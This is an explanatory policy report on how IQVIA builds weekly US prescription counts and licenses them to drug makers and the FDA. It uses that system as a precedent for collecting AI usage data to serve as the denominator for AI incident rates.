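# Prescription Tracking as a Precedent for Monitoring AI Use, and Who Should Hold the Usage Data

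## What is prescription tracking, and why compare it with AI use?

Prescription tracking is the business of collecting sales records from pharmacies and turning them into regular counts of the drugs patients receive. In the United States, the health-data and clinical-research company IQVIA issues one such count, the National Prescription Audit, weekly and monthly. Drug makers buy the counts to see how their products are selling. People who study drug safety use them to interpret reports of side effects, which mean little unless they know how many people took the drug.

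AI products now reach billions of people, and a few governments have begun to require reports when those products cause serious harm. No organisation keeps a common count across companies of how much people use these products or what they use them for. It is unclear whether such a count would help monitor AI after its release, or who should keep it.

### From the pharmacy counter to the weekly report

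When a woman collects a refill of her blood-pressure tablets, the pharmacy's software sends a claim to a claims processor, a firm that checks her cover on behalf of her health plan and sends back the amount she owes. Many claims travel through a "switch house", a company that routes these messages between pharmacies and processors. After the sale, the pharmacy has a record of the drug, its strength, the quantity, the date, the prescriber and the method of payment.

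Tracking companies buy prescription records from pharmacies, with a code in place of each patient's name. According to IQVIA's *National Prescription Audit (NPA)* (2026), a product description for customers, the standard suppliers are pharmacies and their software vendors, who send data daily or weekly. Switch houses supply a more specialised version of the data, which separates patients who are starting a treatment from those who are switching to it or staying on it. To make that distinction, IQVIA links each patient's purchases over time through an encrypted identifier.

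IQVIA's reporting week runs from Saturday to Friday, so the Tuesday refill joins the batch that the company gathers at the weekend. Staff check the batch, add an estimate for pharmacies that do not report, and publish a line for each drug. The two most important numbers on that line are TRx and NRx. TRx, or total prescriptions, counts all prescriptions sold to patients in the period, including refills, while NRx counts only new prescriptions. The woman's refill counts towards TRx but not NRx, and it should have counted towards neither if she had never collected it.

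Finally, clients subscribe to the figures. IQVIA lists its intended customers as drug manufacturers, the financial community, advertising agencies, universities, consultants and suppliers, but not regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011), a briefing for the US Congress on a court case about prescription data, described the market among researchers and other non-marketing users as far smaller than the market among drug makers. Drug makers most wanted prescriber-level data, meaning records of what a named doctor had prescribed, because a sales representative who knows a doctor's habits can tailor the visit. Drug-safety work has had to use data from a service that grew up to help companies sell. The national count and the file on each doctor are separate products, but both draw on pharmacies' records.

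Prescription tracking is an old service. IQVIA was formed in 2016, when IMS Health, a health-data company established in 1954, merged with Quintiles, which was founded in 1982 and ran clinical trials for drug makers. The combined company was called QuintilesIMS until 6 November 2017, when it took its present name (IQVIA, 2017). It then had about 55,000 employees in more than 100 countries.

In the 2000s IMS Health's competitors included Verispan, Dendrite and Wolters Kluwer. A current competitor is Symphony Health. ICON's *AI promises big gains* (2026) promotes Symphony's datasets to drug makers for building AI models. ICON, like IQVIA, runs clinical trials. Both IQVIA and Symphony are thus connected to businesses that earn fees from the drug industry in other ways, which is relevant to any claim that they are independent.

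### Why regulators watch drugs after approval

Regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, which are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 patients has roughly a 74 per cent chance of producing no cases. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer liver failure. Training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rank randomised trials as the best type of study for showing what caused an outcome and the weakest for detecting rare outcomes.

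Post-market surveillance means watching for harms from a product after it has gone on sale. Much of it consists of collecting reports. Patients and health professionals may report a suspected side effect to the FDA or to the manufacturer, and manufacturers must tell the agency what they learn. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven databases that together had handled about 6 million reports a year, by the agency's account. That total includes reports about medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco products and animal food as well as medicines.

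To interpret the number of harm reports about a drug, a regulator also needs to know how much the drug is used. Suppose there are 200 reports of liver injury among users of drug A, for which pharmacies sold 10 million prescriptions, and 50 among users of drug B, for which they sold 500,000. Drug A has more reports, but drug B has 100 per million prescriptions compared with 20 for A, so B is the drug to investigate. Dividing the number of reported harms (the numerator) by the amount of use (the denominator) gives the reporting rate.

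The FDA tells users of the new database that they cannot calculate rates of occurrence from its reports, because of under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use the product. This warning is in a notice that users must accept, which the law firm Reed Smith discusses in *FDA AEMS: What the Real-Time Adverse Event Dashboard Means for Litigators*. A prescription count can supply the missing usage figure, which is the denominator of the rate, but it does not correct for events that doctors never report. It is also only a rough measure of how many people take a drug, since one patient with monthly refills accounts for twelve prescriptions a year.

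Even so, a reporting rate can be informative. GEN (2005), a biotechnology trade publication, summarised the FDA's reasoning in an article on the agency's guidance to drug companies. The reporting rate is usually lower than the true rate because many cases go unreported. If it still exceeds the background rate, which is how often people who do not take the drug get the same illness, the true rate may well be high enough to worry about. Regulators can also compare the reporting rates of similar drugs. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, had a markedly higher reporting rate than similar drugs before it was withdrawn in 2001.

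### The same gap in AI

AI developers test a model before release, as drug makers test a drug, but the tests fall short for a somewhat different reason. A drug trial has too few patients, while a model's tests look for failures that the testers thought of. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that real use brings attacks and applications that nobody anticipated. The companies' own monitoring after release is also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

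Reports of harm from AI are accumulating. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news stories, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The European Union's AI Act and a California law now require certain companies to report serious incidents, and a New York law will do so from 2027. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), no other jurisdiction had a reporting duty specific to AI as of May 2026, and the EU bodies that receive these reports have no mandate to pool or publish them.

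Some counts of AI incidents now exist, but Mengesha and colleagues find that for most kinds of harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. Without those data, a rising count of incidents could mean that the systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists have taken more interest. Comparisons between products have the same problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model with more users may accumulate more failures without being any less reliable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), carries a warning, much like the FDA's, that none of its counts estimates how common a failure is or how risky a vendor is.

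Driverless cars are the exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report both every collision, within ten days, and their total mileage, every year. The mileage makes it possible to calculate an incident rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. That would suggest that more driving, not worse driving, kept the number up, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274) and may be noise.

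The same work found that, over the years when both records existed, incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database had almost no correlation (0.123) with the collisions that companies had to report to the state. Dividing the database's incident counts by accurate usage data would therefore still give an unreliable rate.

Chatbots have no equivalent of the mileage return, so analysts have to improvise. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots in the United States encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users who raise them. They started with OpenAI's published figure that around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers and market share, assumed that users of rival chatbots behave the same way, and applied OpenAI's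 test results on how well its models respond.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesirable share (calculated from the rows above) | 60% | 33% |

Harmful responses rose by two-thirds while the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half, and a regulator might respond quite differently to those two facts. The absolute figures are not very reliable, because OpenAI's test results came from deliberately challenging conversations and Google had released no comparable figure for its chatbot, Gemini. The direction is more believable, though Mengesha and colleagues' own model gave only a 58.6 per cent probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation fell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance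 for AI agents, used its own usage index and similarly found that use of AI as a whole rose substantially faster than incidents. That comparison rests on three annual data points, and the study treats it only as evidence of direction.

These analysts are guessing at numbers that somebody already has. Each AI company can see its own traffic, just as each pharmacy can see its own sales. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, describe how the records are split among companies. OpenAI builds, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it sees all of that service's usage. When someone practises French in a paid version of Duolingo, the language-learning app, both Duolingo and the company hosting the underlying model handle the data. If a developer makes a model's weights (the numbers that define it) freely available, anyone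 with suitable hardware can run a copy, and collecting usage data at scale becomes difficult. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments and the public have very little information about how people use AI. The companies publish some figures and have let a few outsiders look further, but nobody collects records from most of the suppliers and adds them up using one method, as IQVIA does for prescriptions.

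One limit of the comparison is that AI use has no agreed unit. Prescription tracking has a ready-made unit in the prescription, and every approved product has a standard code. With AI, one request might produce a recipe, and another might set an agent working for a day.

### What proposals for AI have borrowed from medicine

Writers on AI policy often look to drug safety, mostly as a model for reporting harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for an adverse-event reporting system for AI and includes the FDA's reporting systems for drugs and vaccines among its medical examples. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes gathering individuals' reports about deployed AI systems, cites research on the vaccine system. Both proposals would improve the count of harms, which is the numerator in a rate of harm per use.

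*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists usage data, along with incident data, among the sources that monitors draw on after an AI system is released. The closest comparison to prescription tracking is one row in a table by Stein and colleagues. They suggest that governments ask AI companies what people use their systems for, and they give the FDA's monitoring of drug usage as an analogy. They do not discuss the companies that collect and sell prescription counts, or what happened once those companies held the data. No published paper seems to have developed the comparison in detail, though a forum post or news commentary may have done so.

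Comparing prescription tracking with AI use raises the questions of whether a shared count of AI use would help people monitor safety and, if so, who should hold it. Even if the count would be useful, someone would still have to choose a custodian, the body that would hold several companies' usage data and decide who may see what. Pharmacy records can give safety researchers the denominator they need to calculate rates of harm, but the same records also gave drug companies' sales staff a profile of each doctor they were about to visit.

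## How do pharmacy records become a weekly national count?

Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets collected her refill on Tuesday 24 November 2026, in the reporting week that closed on Friday 27 November. On Saturday, IQVIA takes in the week's files from its data suppliers, and over the weekend it converts them to a common format. From Monday to Wednesday, analysts look for odd trends and faulty records. On Thursday and Friday, they merge the batch with the company's reference files on drugs, pharmacies and health plans, and process it. From that Friday to Monday 7 December, staff check the figures as clients will see them. The standard count reaches clients 10 to 18 days after the week closes.

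Investors seem to get an earlier version. On 4 December, Fierce Pharma's *The Oral GLP-1 Tracker* (2026), a weekly log of prescriptions for two new obesity pills, published IQVIA's figures for that same week, which it got through analysts at the banks Citi and Jefferies. Patients had filled about 152,000 prescriptions for Novo Nordisk's Wegovy pill and 59,000 for Eli Lilly's Foundayo. Both figures were lower than the week before, as the analysts had expected because of a holiday.

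The midweek checks include more than 230 tests, which IQVIA calls edits. *Xponent (XPO) And Xponent Family* (2026), IQVIA's description of its prescriber-level service, gives examples. Some tests check whether a supplier's usual number of stores reported and whether its prescriptions for each day look normal. Others check one store's totals, or the price, quantity, refill number and date on a single transaction. An analyst researches the exceptions. The tests also remove some genuine sales. A compounded medicine, which a pharmacist mixes to order, may never enter the count because it often has an invalid product code or a price outside the expected range.

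### Estimating what silent pharmacies sold

IQVIA has no dispensing records from pharmacies that do not report, so it estimates their sales from what they bought. The purchase data comes from a separate IQVIA service that tracks stock delivered to pharmacies. Suppliers can report these deliveries even if a pharmacy refuses to share its dispensing records. IQVIA's *Drug Distribution Data (DDD)* (2026) describes the service as covering sales of prescription products down to the zip code and, for some buyers, the individual account.

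For each product, IQVIA adds up the dollar value of the stock that reporting pharmacies bought and the number of prescriptions they sold to patients. It divides the first by the second to get the dollars of stock per prescription. IQVIA then applies similar ratios to the stock that each non-reporting pharmacy bought to estimate how many prescriptions it sold.

In an invented example, reporting pharmacies bought $100,000 of a drug and sold 500 prescriptions for it, or one for every $200 of stock. The estimate for a pharmacy that bought $12,000 of the drug but didn't report its sales is therefore 60 prescriptions. If that pharmacy bought none, the estimate is zero, regardless of how many prescriptions nearby pharmacies sold.

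IQVIA also gives nearby stores more weight than distant ones, because neighbouring pharmacies tend to serve the same doctors' patients and so probably fill similar prescriptions. Suppose a nearby reporting pharmacy sells five prescriptions per $1,000 of stock, and a more distant one sells four, perhaps because its customers collect larger supplies at a time. An equal average of 4.5 gives an estimate of 54 prescriptions for the non-reporting pharmacy. If the nearer store has three times the weight, the average rises to 4.75 and the estimate to 57. IQVIA's descriptions do not give the actual weights.

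This calculation uses list prices, so private discounts don't affect the ratio. The same number of boxes has the same dollar value even if one chain has negotiated a better deal than another.

However, stock is an imperfect guide to sales because pharmacies buy drugs before they sell them. The problem is worst at a launch. Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2026 to 31 March 2026* (2026) attributes part of the company's early revenue from the Wegovy pill to wholesalers and telehealth firms stocking up before the drug went on sale. The error cancels out in the ratio if reporting and non-reporting pharmacies stock up at the same rate, but otherwise IQVIA will attribute too many or too few prescriptions to the non-reporting ones.

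The ordinary ratio is a poor fit for drugs that their makers supply through only a few pharmacies. IQVIA estimates the volume of each of these products separately and adds it to the projection.

How much this matters depends on coverage, the share of all prescriptions that the reporting pharmacies account for. IQVIA publishes a coverage figure for each of the three channels in the National Prescription Audit. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

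| Channel | Coverage, 2024 | Prescriptions in every 1,000 that do not come from reporting pharmacies | Error in the count if IQVIA overestimates these by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | about 94% | 60 | 1.2% |
| Long-term care | about 76% | 240 | 4.8% |
| Mail | about 67% | 330 | 6.6% |

A retail figure is therefore close to a direct count, while roughly a third of the mail figure is an estimate. This makes the total for a drug sold mainly by mail much less certain than the total for one sold mainly at retail pharmacies, even when both appear in the same report. Coverage is also partly an estimate, because IQVIA has to estimate the total number of prescriptions to calculate the share it sees.

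Mail prescriptions are harder to project for another reason: a mail pharmacy in Ohio may serve patients in forty states through a contract with their health plan, so data from nearby pharmacies are little help in estimating how much it dispenses. IQVIA still uses stock dollars to estimate the size of the mail channel for the national count. But it adds no estimate for missing mail pharmacies to Xponent, its file on individual doctors. Xponent's mail figures cover only about 72 per cent of prescriptions, so a doctor whose patients order by mail will appear to prescribe less than he does.

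IQVIA tells clients that its estimates contain sampling error and should be used with confidence intervals. Press reports tend to omit the intervals. For example, Fierce Pharma, citing Citi, gave Foundayo's record for one week in September as 64,268 prescriptions.

### Late, reversed, missing and blocked records

IQVIA also adjusts for records from the reporting pharmacies that arrive after it has closed the week. The share that arrives late tends to be the same each week, so the company raises the total by a factor based on past weeks. If 2 per cent of records usually arrive late, for instance, it would raise a count of 9,800 to 10,000.

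Reversed sales inflate the count. A pharmacy may fill a prescription and send the claim, then cancel it when nobody collects the drug. The best safeguard is the date the patient collected it. IQVIA has this "sold date" for about 85 per cent of the prescriptions its retail suppliers report. For pharmacies that cannot supply it, the company uses a factor for typical cancellations to reduce the total.

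When a supplier sends no data, or data that fail the checks, IQVIA estimates the missing figures from the store's earlier sales, adjusted for the trend in surrounding pharmacies. If a store usually sells 1,000 prescriptions a week and sales in its district have just fallen by 5 per cent, IQVIA would record 950. This is sensible when a file has gone missing, but less so when the store has closed after a flood, because the estimate then includes sales that never happened.

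Clients will not usually know which of the two has occurred. IQVIA does not ordinarily announce short imputations, and says only that it "may" tell clients about those lasting 13 weeks or more. An investor who watches one brand for a quarter could be looking at imputed figures for part of that time. Safety researchers could miss sudden changes in use, which are often worth investigating, because imputation tends to smooth them out.

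Blocked data are records that a pharmacy, manufacturer or health plan keeps from a tracking company such as IQVIA, usually under a contract. A mail pharmacy that withholds one health plan's records may still report a total, and IQVIA then scales up the records it has to match. If the plan accounts for a fifth of the pharmacy's volume, IQVIA would multiply the counts from the other four-fifths by 1.25. For any single drug, this works only if members of the blocked plan use it about as much as the pharmacy's other customers do. When a supplier withholds a product altogether, IQVIA receives neither records nor a total, so it makes no adjustment and the published count for that product is too low.

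IQVIA also deliberately leaves out prescriptions in Puerto Rico, products without a valid code, and "free goods", the drugs that assistance programmes give to poor patients. It includes drugs that insurers pay for as medical treatment, such as some infusions, only when a pharmacy reports them. These omissions matter little to a sales manager, because a free prescription brings in no revenue. However, a patient who got a drug free can still suffer a side effect, and would then appear among the reported harms but not in the count of use.

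### The Change Healthcare cyberattack

On 21 February 2024, hackers disrupted Change Healthcare, a switch house owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth confirmed that 90 per cent of the country's 70,000 pharmacies had to change how they handled claims, according to the pharmacists' association NCPA (2024).

IQVIA's *Monitoring the Cyberattack* (2024), a briefing for clients a month after the attack, rated the effect on the National Prescription Audit as "No Impact". National prescription volume fell by 1.2 per cent in the week of the attack and rose by 2.9 per cent the next week, both well within the normal variation that winter. Pharmacies kept recording sales while their connection to insurers was down, and IQVIA explains that it gets most of its prescription data directly from pharmacies and uses switch houses only as a supplement.

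The direct feeds also showed that the share of retail prescriptions that patients paid for in cash rose from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent in the week of the attack, before gradually falling back. A count built on claims would probably have missed this rise, because a patient who gives up on using insurance and pays cash generates no claim.

IQVIA's figures for medical claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers, show what happens without such feeds. Weekly volume fell by about a quarter when the attack came, and by mid-March it was more than a third below its earlier level. Even claims for heart attacks dropped steeply, though heart attacks had presumably not become less common, and IQVIA concluded that the drop reflected missing data rather than less care. On 22 March, IQVIA still did not know when the company would resume sending it data. Once the data resumed, it expected to need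 four more weeks to restore pharmacy claims and five to restore medical claims.

IQVIA itself reached the verdict of "No Impact", and it was addressing paying customers while presenting its sourcing as better than its rivals'. IQVIA does not announce short imputations, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the steady line in those weeks came from records and how much from estimates. The explanation is still plausible, because the sales data that relied on direct feeds held up while the claims data that relied on intermediaries collapsed. By October, IQVIA was calling the health data system "fragile" in *The Cyberattack of 2024* (2024).

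### Sales that bypass the usual pharmacy

Drug makers have begun selling directly to patients, which poses a slower threat to the count. Many American health plans do not cover obesity drugs, so Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk offer them for cash through their own services, LillyDirect and NovoCare, at a fixed monthly price with home delivery. In the IQVIA analysis *Non-Traditional Channels*, Greenwalt, Landsman and colleagues (2026) expect these programmes to last and spread beyond obesity. Telehealth companies, whose doctors prescribe online, sell the same drugs.

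IQVIA has captured these sales unevenly. Its first count of the Wegovy pill, in January 2026, was 3,071 prescriptions in four days. That included sales through retail pharmacies but not through NovoCare, according to a Barclays analysis cited in pharmaphorum's *Wegovy pill shows strong early uptake, as rival looms*. A wide gap remained in April. Novo Nordisk reported more than 200,000 prescriptions for the pill in the week ending 17 April, while IQVIA's figure for the following week, as reported by Jefferies, was about 135,000, a third less.

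Novo Nordisk has an interest in the higher number, but IQVIA's counts of injectable Wegovy suggest that the company was not simply inflating all its figures. Novo Nordisk put sales of the injection at around 270,000 a week in mid-April, and IQVIA's figures for two weeks later imply about 295,000. So IQVIA was missing sales of the pill in particular, which Novo Nordisk sold largely to people paying for themselves and through nine telehealth companies.

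The evidence that IQVIA undercounted early Foundayo prescriptions is less clear than investors' comments at the time suggested. *Another twist in obesity pills showdown* (2026), a news report reposted on the Awesome Capital blog, quotes an analyst at the investment bank Leerink who called the early figures "significantly understated". Citi's analysts noted that Eli Lilly reported some 20,000 patients at the end of April, when IQVIA was recording only 7,335 prescriptions a week. But patients on a monthly supply do not buy every week. IQVIA's first four weekly counts add up to roughly 17,000 or 18,000 prescriptions, so the shortfall may have been small.

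The mix of channels also suggests that IQVIA's count included some telehealth orders, perhaps because a mail pharmacy that reports to IQVIA filled them. Eli Lilly told Jefferies that 45 per cent of early Foundayo prescriptions came through LillyDirect, 35 per cent through telehealth and 20 per cent through ordinary retail. In IQVIA's count, 82 per cent came through the mail channel. If IQVIA had counted LillyDirect and retail but no telehealth, mail would have made up only about 69 per cent.

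That would fit what IQVIA tells its clients about online pharmacies. Many of these pharmacies pass their orders to an existing retail or mail pharmacy, and IQVIA sees the sale if that partner supplies it with data. The arrangement can change at any time. Pharmacy records also don't mark prescriptions that began with an online consultation, so the standard reports cannot show how many did. IQVIA's *Why obesity requires a new evidence paradigm* (2026) lists poor insight into how patients get their drugs among the blind spots of common data on obesity.

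Direct sales can be counted like any others if they go through an established channel with a pharmacy that reports its prescriptions. Eli Lilly's injection Zepbound comes in vials that, in early 2026, were available only through LillyDirect. Greenwalt and colleagues followed vial users for 180 days to see how long they stayed on treatment. In late June, IQVIA's weekly figures included 289,000 prescriptions for the direct-to-consumer vials and a newer pen, out of about 664,000 for Zepbound in total.

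IQVIA may have undercounted both manufacturers' pills. In September, Citi was still warning that IQVIA might be missing telehealth sales of Foundayo. In November, a Novo Nordisk executive said that many of the company's partners "don't report to IQVIA in absolute terms", and that IQVIA had consistently captured less of the Wegovy pill than of Foundayo. Both could be true, and nobody outside the companies can work out which pill's figure is further off.

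If IQVIA counts 135,000 prescriptions when patients bought 200,000, dividing reported side effects by IQVIA's count gives a reporting rate about 48% too high. If IQVIA counts a larger share of a rival pill's prescriptions, a comparison of the two pills' reporting rates will also be wrong.

The weekly count can also rise because IQVIA finds more of the existing prescriptions. Foundayo's count rose by 16 per cent in one week last summer, but Citi cautioned, according to Fierce Pharma, that nobody could tell how much of the growth came from patients and how much from IQVIA getting better at finding telehealth orders. For another week, in May, IQVIA had to use a "best-estimate" tally. Jefferies put Foundayo's sales for that week at about 11,700 and Citi put them at about 16,000, both citing IQVIA.

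### Checking the count against stock

IQVIA can catch some of its own mistakes because it measures both the stock going into pharmacies and the prescriptions they fill. The stock figures let it estimate the size of a pharmacy that reports nothing and check the records of those that do report. If a drug is flowing into pharmacies much faster than the recorded prescriptions can account for, either the pharmacies are building up stock or records are missing.

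The two measures are not fully independent. IQVIA's *National Sales Perspectives (NSP)* (2026), a description of its national estimate of drug sales by value, explains that the company uses retail data from the National Prescription Audit to help estimate the stock going into chain and food-store warehouses that do not report. For those stores, agreement between the sales estimate and the prescription count is weak evidence that either is accurate, since one is partly made from the other. The mail figures in the sales estimate record what reporting mail pharmacies sold, not what they bought. IQVIA also does not estimate direct sales to pharmacies or hospitals by manufacturers that do not report their shipments, so a gap in the prescription count can also appear in the stock data.

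A count of AI use would need a second measure of this kind, from someone other than the companies reporting their own traffic. One candidate is cloud providers' records of the computing power they sell to AI developers. These records would measure the computing power used to run models rather than the number of people served, and they would omit any developer that runs its models in its own data centres, much as the stock data can omit a drug maker that sells direct.

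## Who controls the prescription data once a tracking company holds it?

Two sets of contracts govern prescription data. Pharmacies and other data suppliers license their records to a tracking company and limit what it may do with them. The tracking company then licenses its counts to clients and adds its own limits. Patients are not party to either set of contracts. A regulator that wants the counts for drug safety usually buys them as a client, alongside the drug makers it regulates.

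### What suppliers can demand

IQVIA's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 says the company has about 150,000 data suppliers worldwide. IQVIA typically signs long-term contracts with many of them. It warns investors that a supplier may raise the price, tighten the restrictions or refuse to license the data when a contract is new or up for renewal. IQVIA considers no single supplier material to its business, but a national pharmacy chain could still matter a great deal to the count of American retail prescriptions.

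It is hard to establish how much pharmacies earn from their records. IQVIA's *Third Party Access (TPA) Portal*, a guide for clients, says the company invests "hundreds of millions of dollars" a year in market data for more than 100 countries. That figure does not separate payments to suppliers from processing costs.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which supplies some of the information about doctors that IQVIA attaches to prescriptions, does have a public price list. IQVIA's *Understanding 2025 AMA Data and Fees* (2024) lists what the AMA charges when a client wants an outside contractor to use that information. A contractor that needs continuing access pays $21,000 a year for each client, up to a limit of $105,000. A firm that hires out sales staff pays $150,000. Many projects of 90 days or less are free. These fees cover letting one more company use the data, so they are a poor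 guide to the price of the original pharmacy records.

Suppliers also control what IQVIA receives and what it can pass on. IQVIA tells clients that it has no influence over data blocked under other companies' contracts, and that blocking is more common among mail pharmacies. Its own supply contracts prevent it from giving clients figures for individual pharmacies.

That last restriction keeps a pharmacy's rivals from learning what it sells. It also limits what a safety investigator can learn from an ordinary licence. If several people fall ill after taking tablets from one pharmacy, the investigator can't look up how many other customers bought the same product there and would have to ask the pharmacy.

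### The penalty for blocking a drug's data

Manufacturers sometimes have reasons to keep their sales out of the data. A company that sells a drug through only a few pharmacies, for example, may not want competitors to see where it sells well. To discourage this, IQVIA bars manufacturers that block their own data from receiving figures below the national level on competing products.

If a company that makes a multiple sclerosis drug tells its pharmacies not to report sales to IQVIA, its managers can no longer see which districts or doctors favour a rival's drug. Drug makers buy prescription data largely to direct their sales staff, so the company could lose more than it gains from secrecy.

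The rule works because the manufacturer is both a source of data and a customer for it. A pharmacy or health plan that withholds records faces no such penalty. The rule also puts little pressure on a manufacturer whose drug has no close competitor, as is the case for some new drugs for rare diseases. Safety researchers have little other evidence about these drugs. IQVIA adopted the rule for commercial reasons, but where it works, it also keeps products from being left out of safety studies.

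### What clients may do with the count

Clients license the data for internal use rather than buying it, and they need IQVIA's written consent to show it to anyone outside the organisation. IQVIA defines its data to include anything a client derives from it and any combination of it with the client's own data. If a drug maker divides its own count of harm reports by IQVIA's count of prescriptions, the resulting reporting rate therefore appears to fall under IQVIA's terms.

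A client that wants a consultant or software company to work with the data must request a separate licence for each one. More than 2,000 such vendors take part. IQVIA says it approves the vast majority of requests, and only one executive on its legal team may refuse them. But these vendors would be helping paying clients, so the approval rate does not show how IQVIA would treat someone who wanted to publish a criticism of a client's drug or of the count itself.

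Other terms make the count harder to check. Clients may not reverse engineer the count to identify unreported data. Users of Xponent, the file on individual doctors, may not discuss the figures with doctors or pharmacists. This rule may spare doctors awkward conversations with sales representatives, but it also stops a client who sees an odd number from asking the pharmacy about it. Vendors may not compare their own data with IQVIA's unless their licence expressly allows it, and then only for the benefit of the client that requested the licence. A rival data company working for a drug maker might be well placed to notice an error, but it could not publish the error.

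### Prescription counts in court

A lawsuit over a drug's side effects may depend on how many people took it, and the manufacturer will often have IQVIA's estimate. IQVIA's *Data Disclosure Policy* (2022) requires the manufacturer to get a consent letter from IQVIA before disclosing the figures. In an American case, IQVIA also requires a protective order, a court order that limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. The manufacturer must mark the data at the highest available level of confidentiality and help IQVIA keep them from the public.

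The same policy covers government investigations, including those involving a subpoena. In these cases, IQVIA requires some other legal protection for the data instead of the protective order.

IQVIA also declines to explain the numbers. Its consent does not commit it to providing an expert, testimony or an opinion on either side's case. It describes the data as "highly reliable" for sales, marketing and research, but says they are open to error and "not intended to be used as direct evidence or to establish any fact".

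The disclaimer is partly ordinary legal caution, and it does not make the counts useless for safety, since research is among the purposes for which IQVIA vouches for them. But a safety finding may eventually be challenged in court, and IQVIA, which knows the most about how the denominator was made, has reserved the right to stay silent there. The parties can buy data from IQVIA specifically for a case, which this policy does not cover, but that data would still be an estimate.

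### The FDA as a customer

The FDA described itself in *Managing the Risks From Medical Product Use* as a long-time customer of IMS Health and named the National Prescription Audit as a source for calculating reporting rates. The table lists some of the agency's larger purchases of prescription data since 2011. Source Healthcare Analytics is a subsidiary of Symphony Health, which acquired it from Wolters Kluwer before the 2014 award.

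| Date of award | Company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Source Healthcare Analytics | $8.1 million |
| September 2011 | SDI Health | $7.0 million |
| September 2011 | IMS Government Solutions | $3.8 million |
| September 2014 | IMS Government Solutions | $18.4 million |
| September 2014 | Source Healthcare Analytics | $16.3 million |
| July 2025 | IQVIA Government Solutions (hospital data) | up to $4.5 million |
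| August 2025 | Source Healthcare Analytics | up to $16.8 million |

The 2011 figures come from SAM Daily (2011), which reprints US procurement notices. *FDA to Spend $16M to Track National Prescribing Trends* (Gaffney, 2014) gives the value of Symphony Health Solutions' 2014 contract as $16,289,189. Symphony announced that the contract would run for five years. The FDA wanted to know which drugs patients were taking, for how long and in what combinations, without learning who the patients were.

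The parallel award to IMS shows what a large public customer can ask for. According to SAM Daily's *Access to Outpatient Prescription and Patient Level Drug* (2014), the FDA wanted unlimited direct access for its staff and the ability to download large datasets for drug-safety studies. It also specified that the projection methods be "transparent to FDA personnel". The FDA was asking for more than outsiders can see, since IQVIA's public descriptions leave out details such as the weights it gives to nearby pharmacies.

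The FDA's current contract for data on prescriptions outside hospitals runs for two years from August 2025 and drew five bids, according to HigherGov's database of government contracts (*75F40125D00021*, 2025). The first order under it is worth up to $13.1 million and had two bidders, according to HigherGov's *75F40125D00021-75F40125F19001* (2025). G2Xchange reported that the FDA had planned to choose about two companies, plus a small business. The contract for hospital data went only to IQVIA's government subsidiary, according to HigherGov's *75F40125D00014*.

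This arrangement is a good bargain for the FDA in some respects. The two 2014 contracts together cost about $7 million a year if spread evenly over five years, and they let the agency use national data that drug makers were already paying companies to collect. IQVIA has more than 10,000 clients, none of which provides a tenth of its revenue, so the count does not depend on one government budget. A regulator that collected the data itself would have to pay for the whole system and persuade pharmacies to report.

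Buying from two companies also lets the FDA compare their estimates. Buyers cannot always do this. *IQVIA* (2025), a UK Health Security Agency contract notice from November 2025, records a purchase of data on antibiotics and similar drugs dispensed privately, which only IQVIA collects. The data cost only £38,768 before tax, so depending on one supplier need not be expensive, but the agency could not buy a second count for comparison.

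### Publishing and checking the results

The FDA cannot publish whatever it finds in licensed data. *Standards for Data Management and Analytic Processes* (2008), an internal FDA manual, told drug-safety analysts to check the vendor's agreement before disclosing anything outside the agency. They could generally use only summary data in reports and presentations. They also had to get any clearance the agreement required before presenting results to outsiders, and might need special permission to include a colleague from outside the FDA.

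These rules date from 2008, but some form of clearance has continued. According to GovSignals' listing of the tender, *Access to Outpatient Longitudinal Data IDIQ*, the documents the FDA issued to bidders in 2025 included "Data Disclosure Clearance Procedures" and the accompanying forms. A clearance rule can be harmless if the vendor checks only that nobody has released raw records, but it would be a serious problem if the vendor could delay a warning about a client's drug. The wording of the FDA's contracts determines which of these it has accepted.

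Universities can subscribe too. In a 2026 fact sheet, IQVIA offers them monthly access to its national sales and prescription data, including figures by state and, in some cases, by patients' age and sex. It promotes the service for publishable research, grant applications and teaching, so academics, unlike drug makers, are not confined to internal use. A researcher could use these data to calculate and publish a drug's reporting rate. However, the service does not follow individual patients from a prescription to an illness, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether the people who took the drug were the ones who fell ill.

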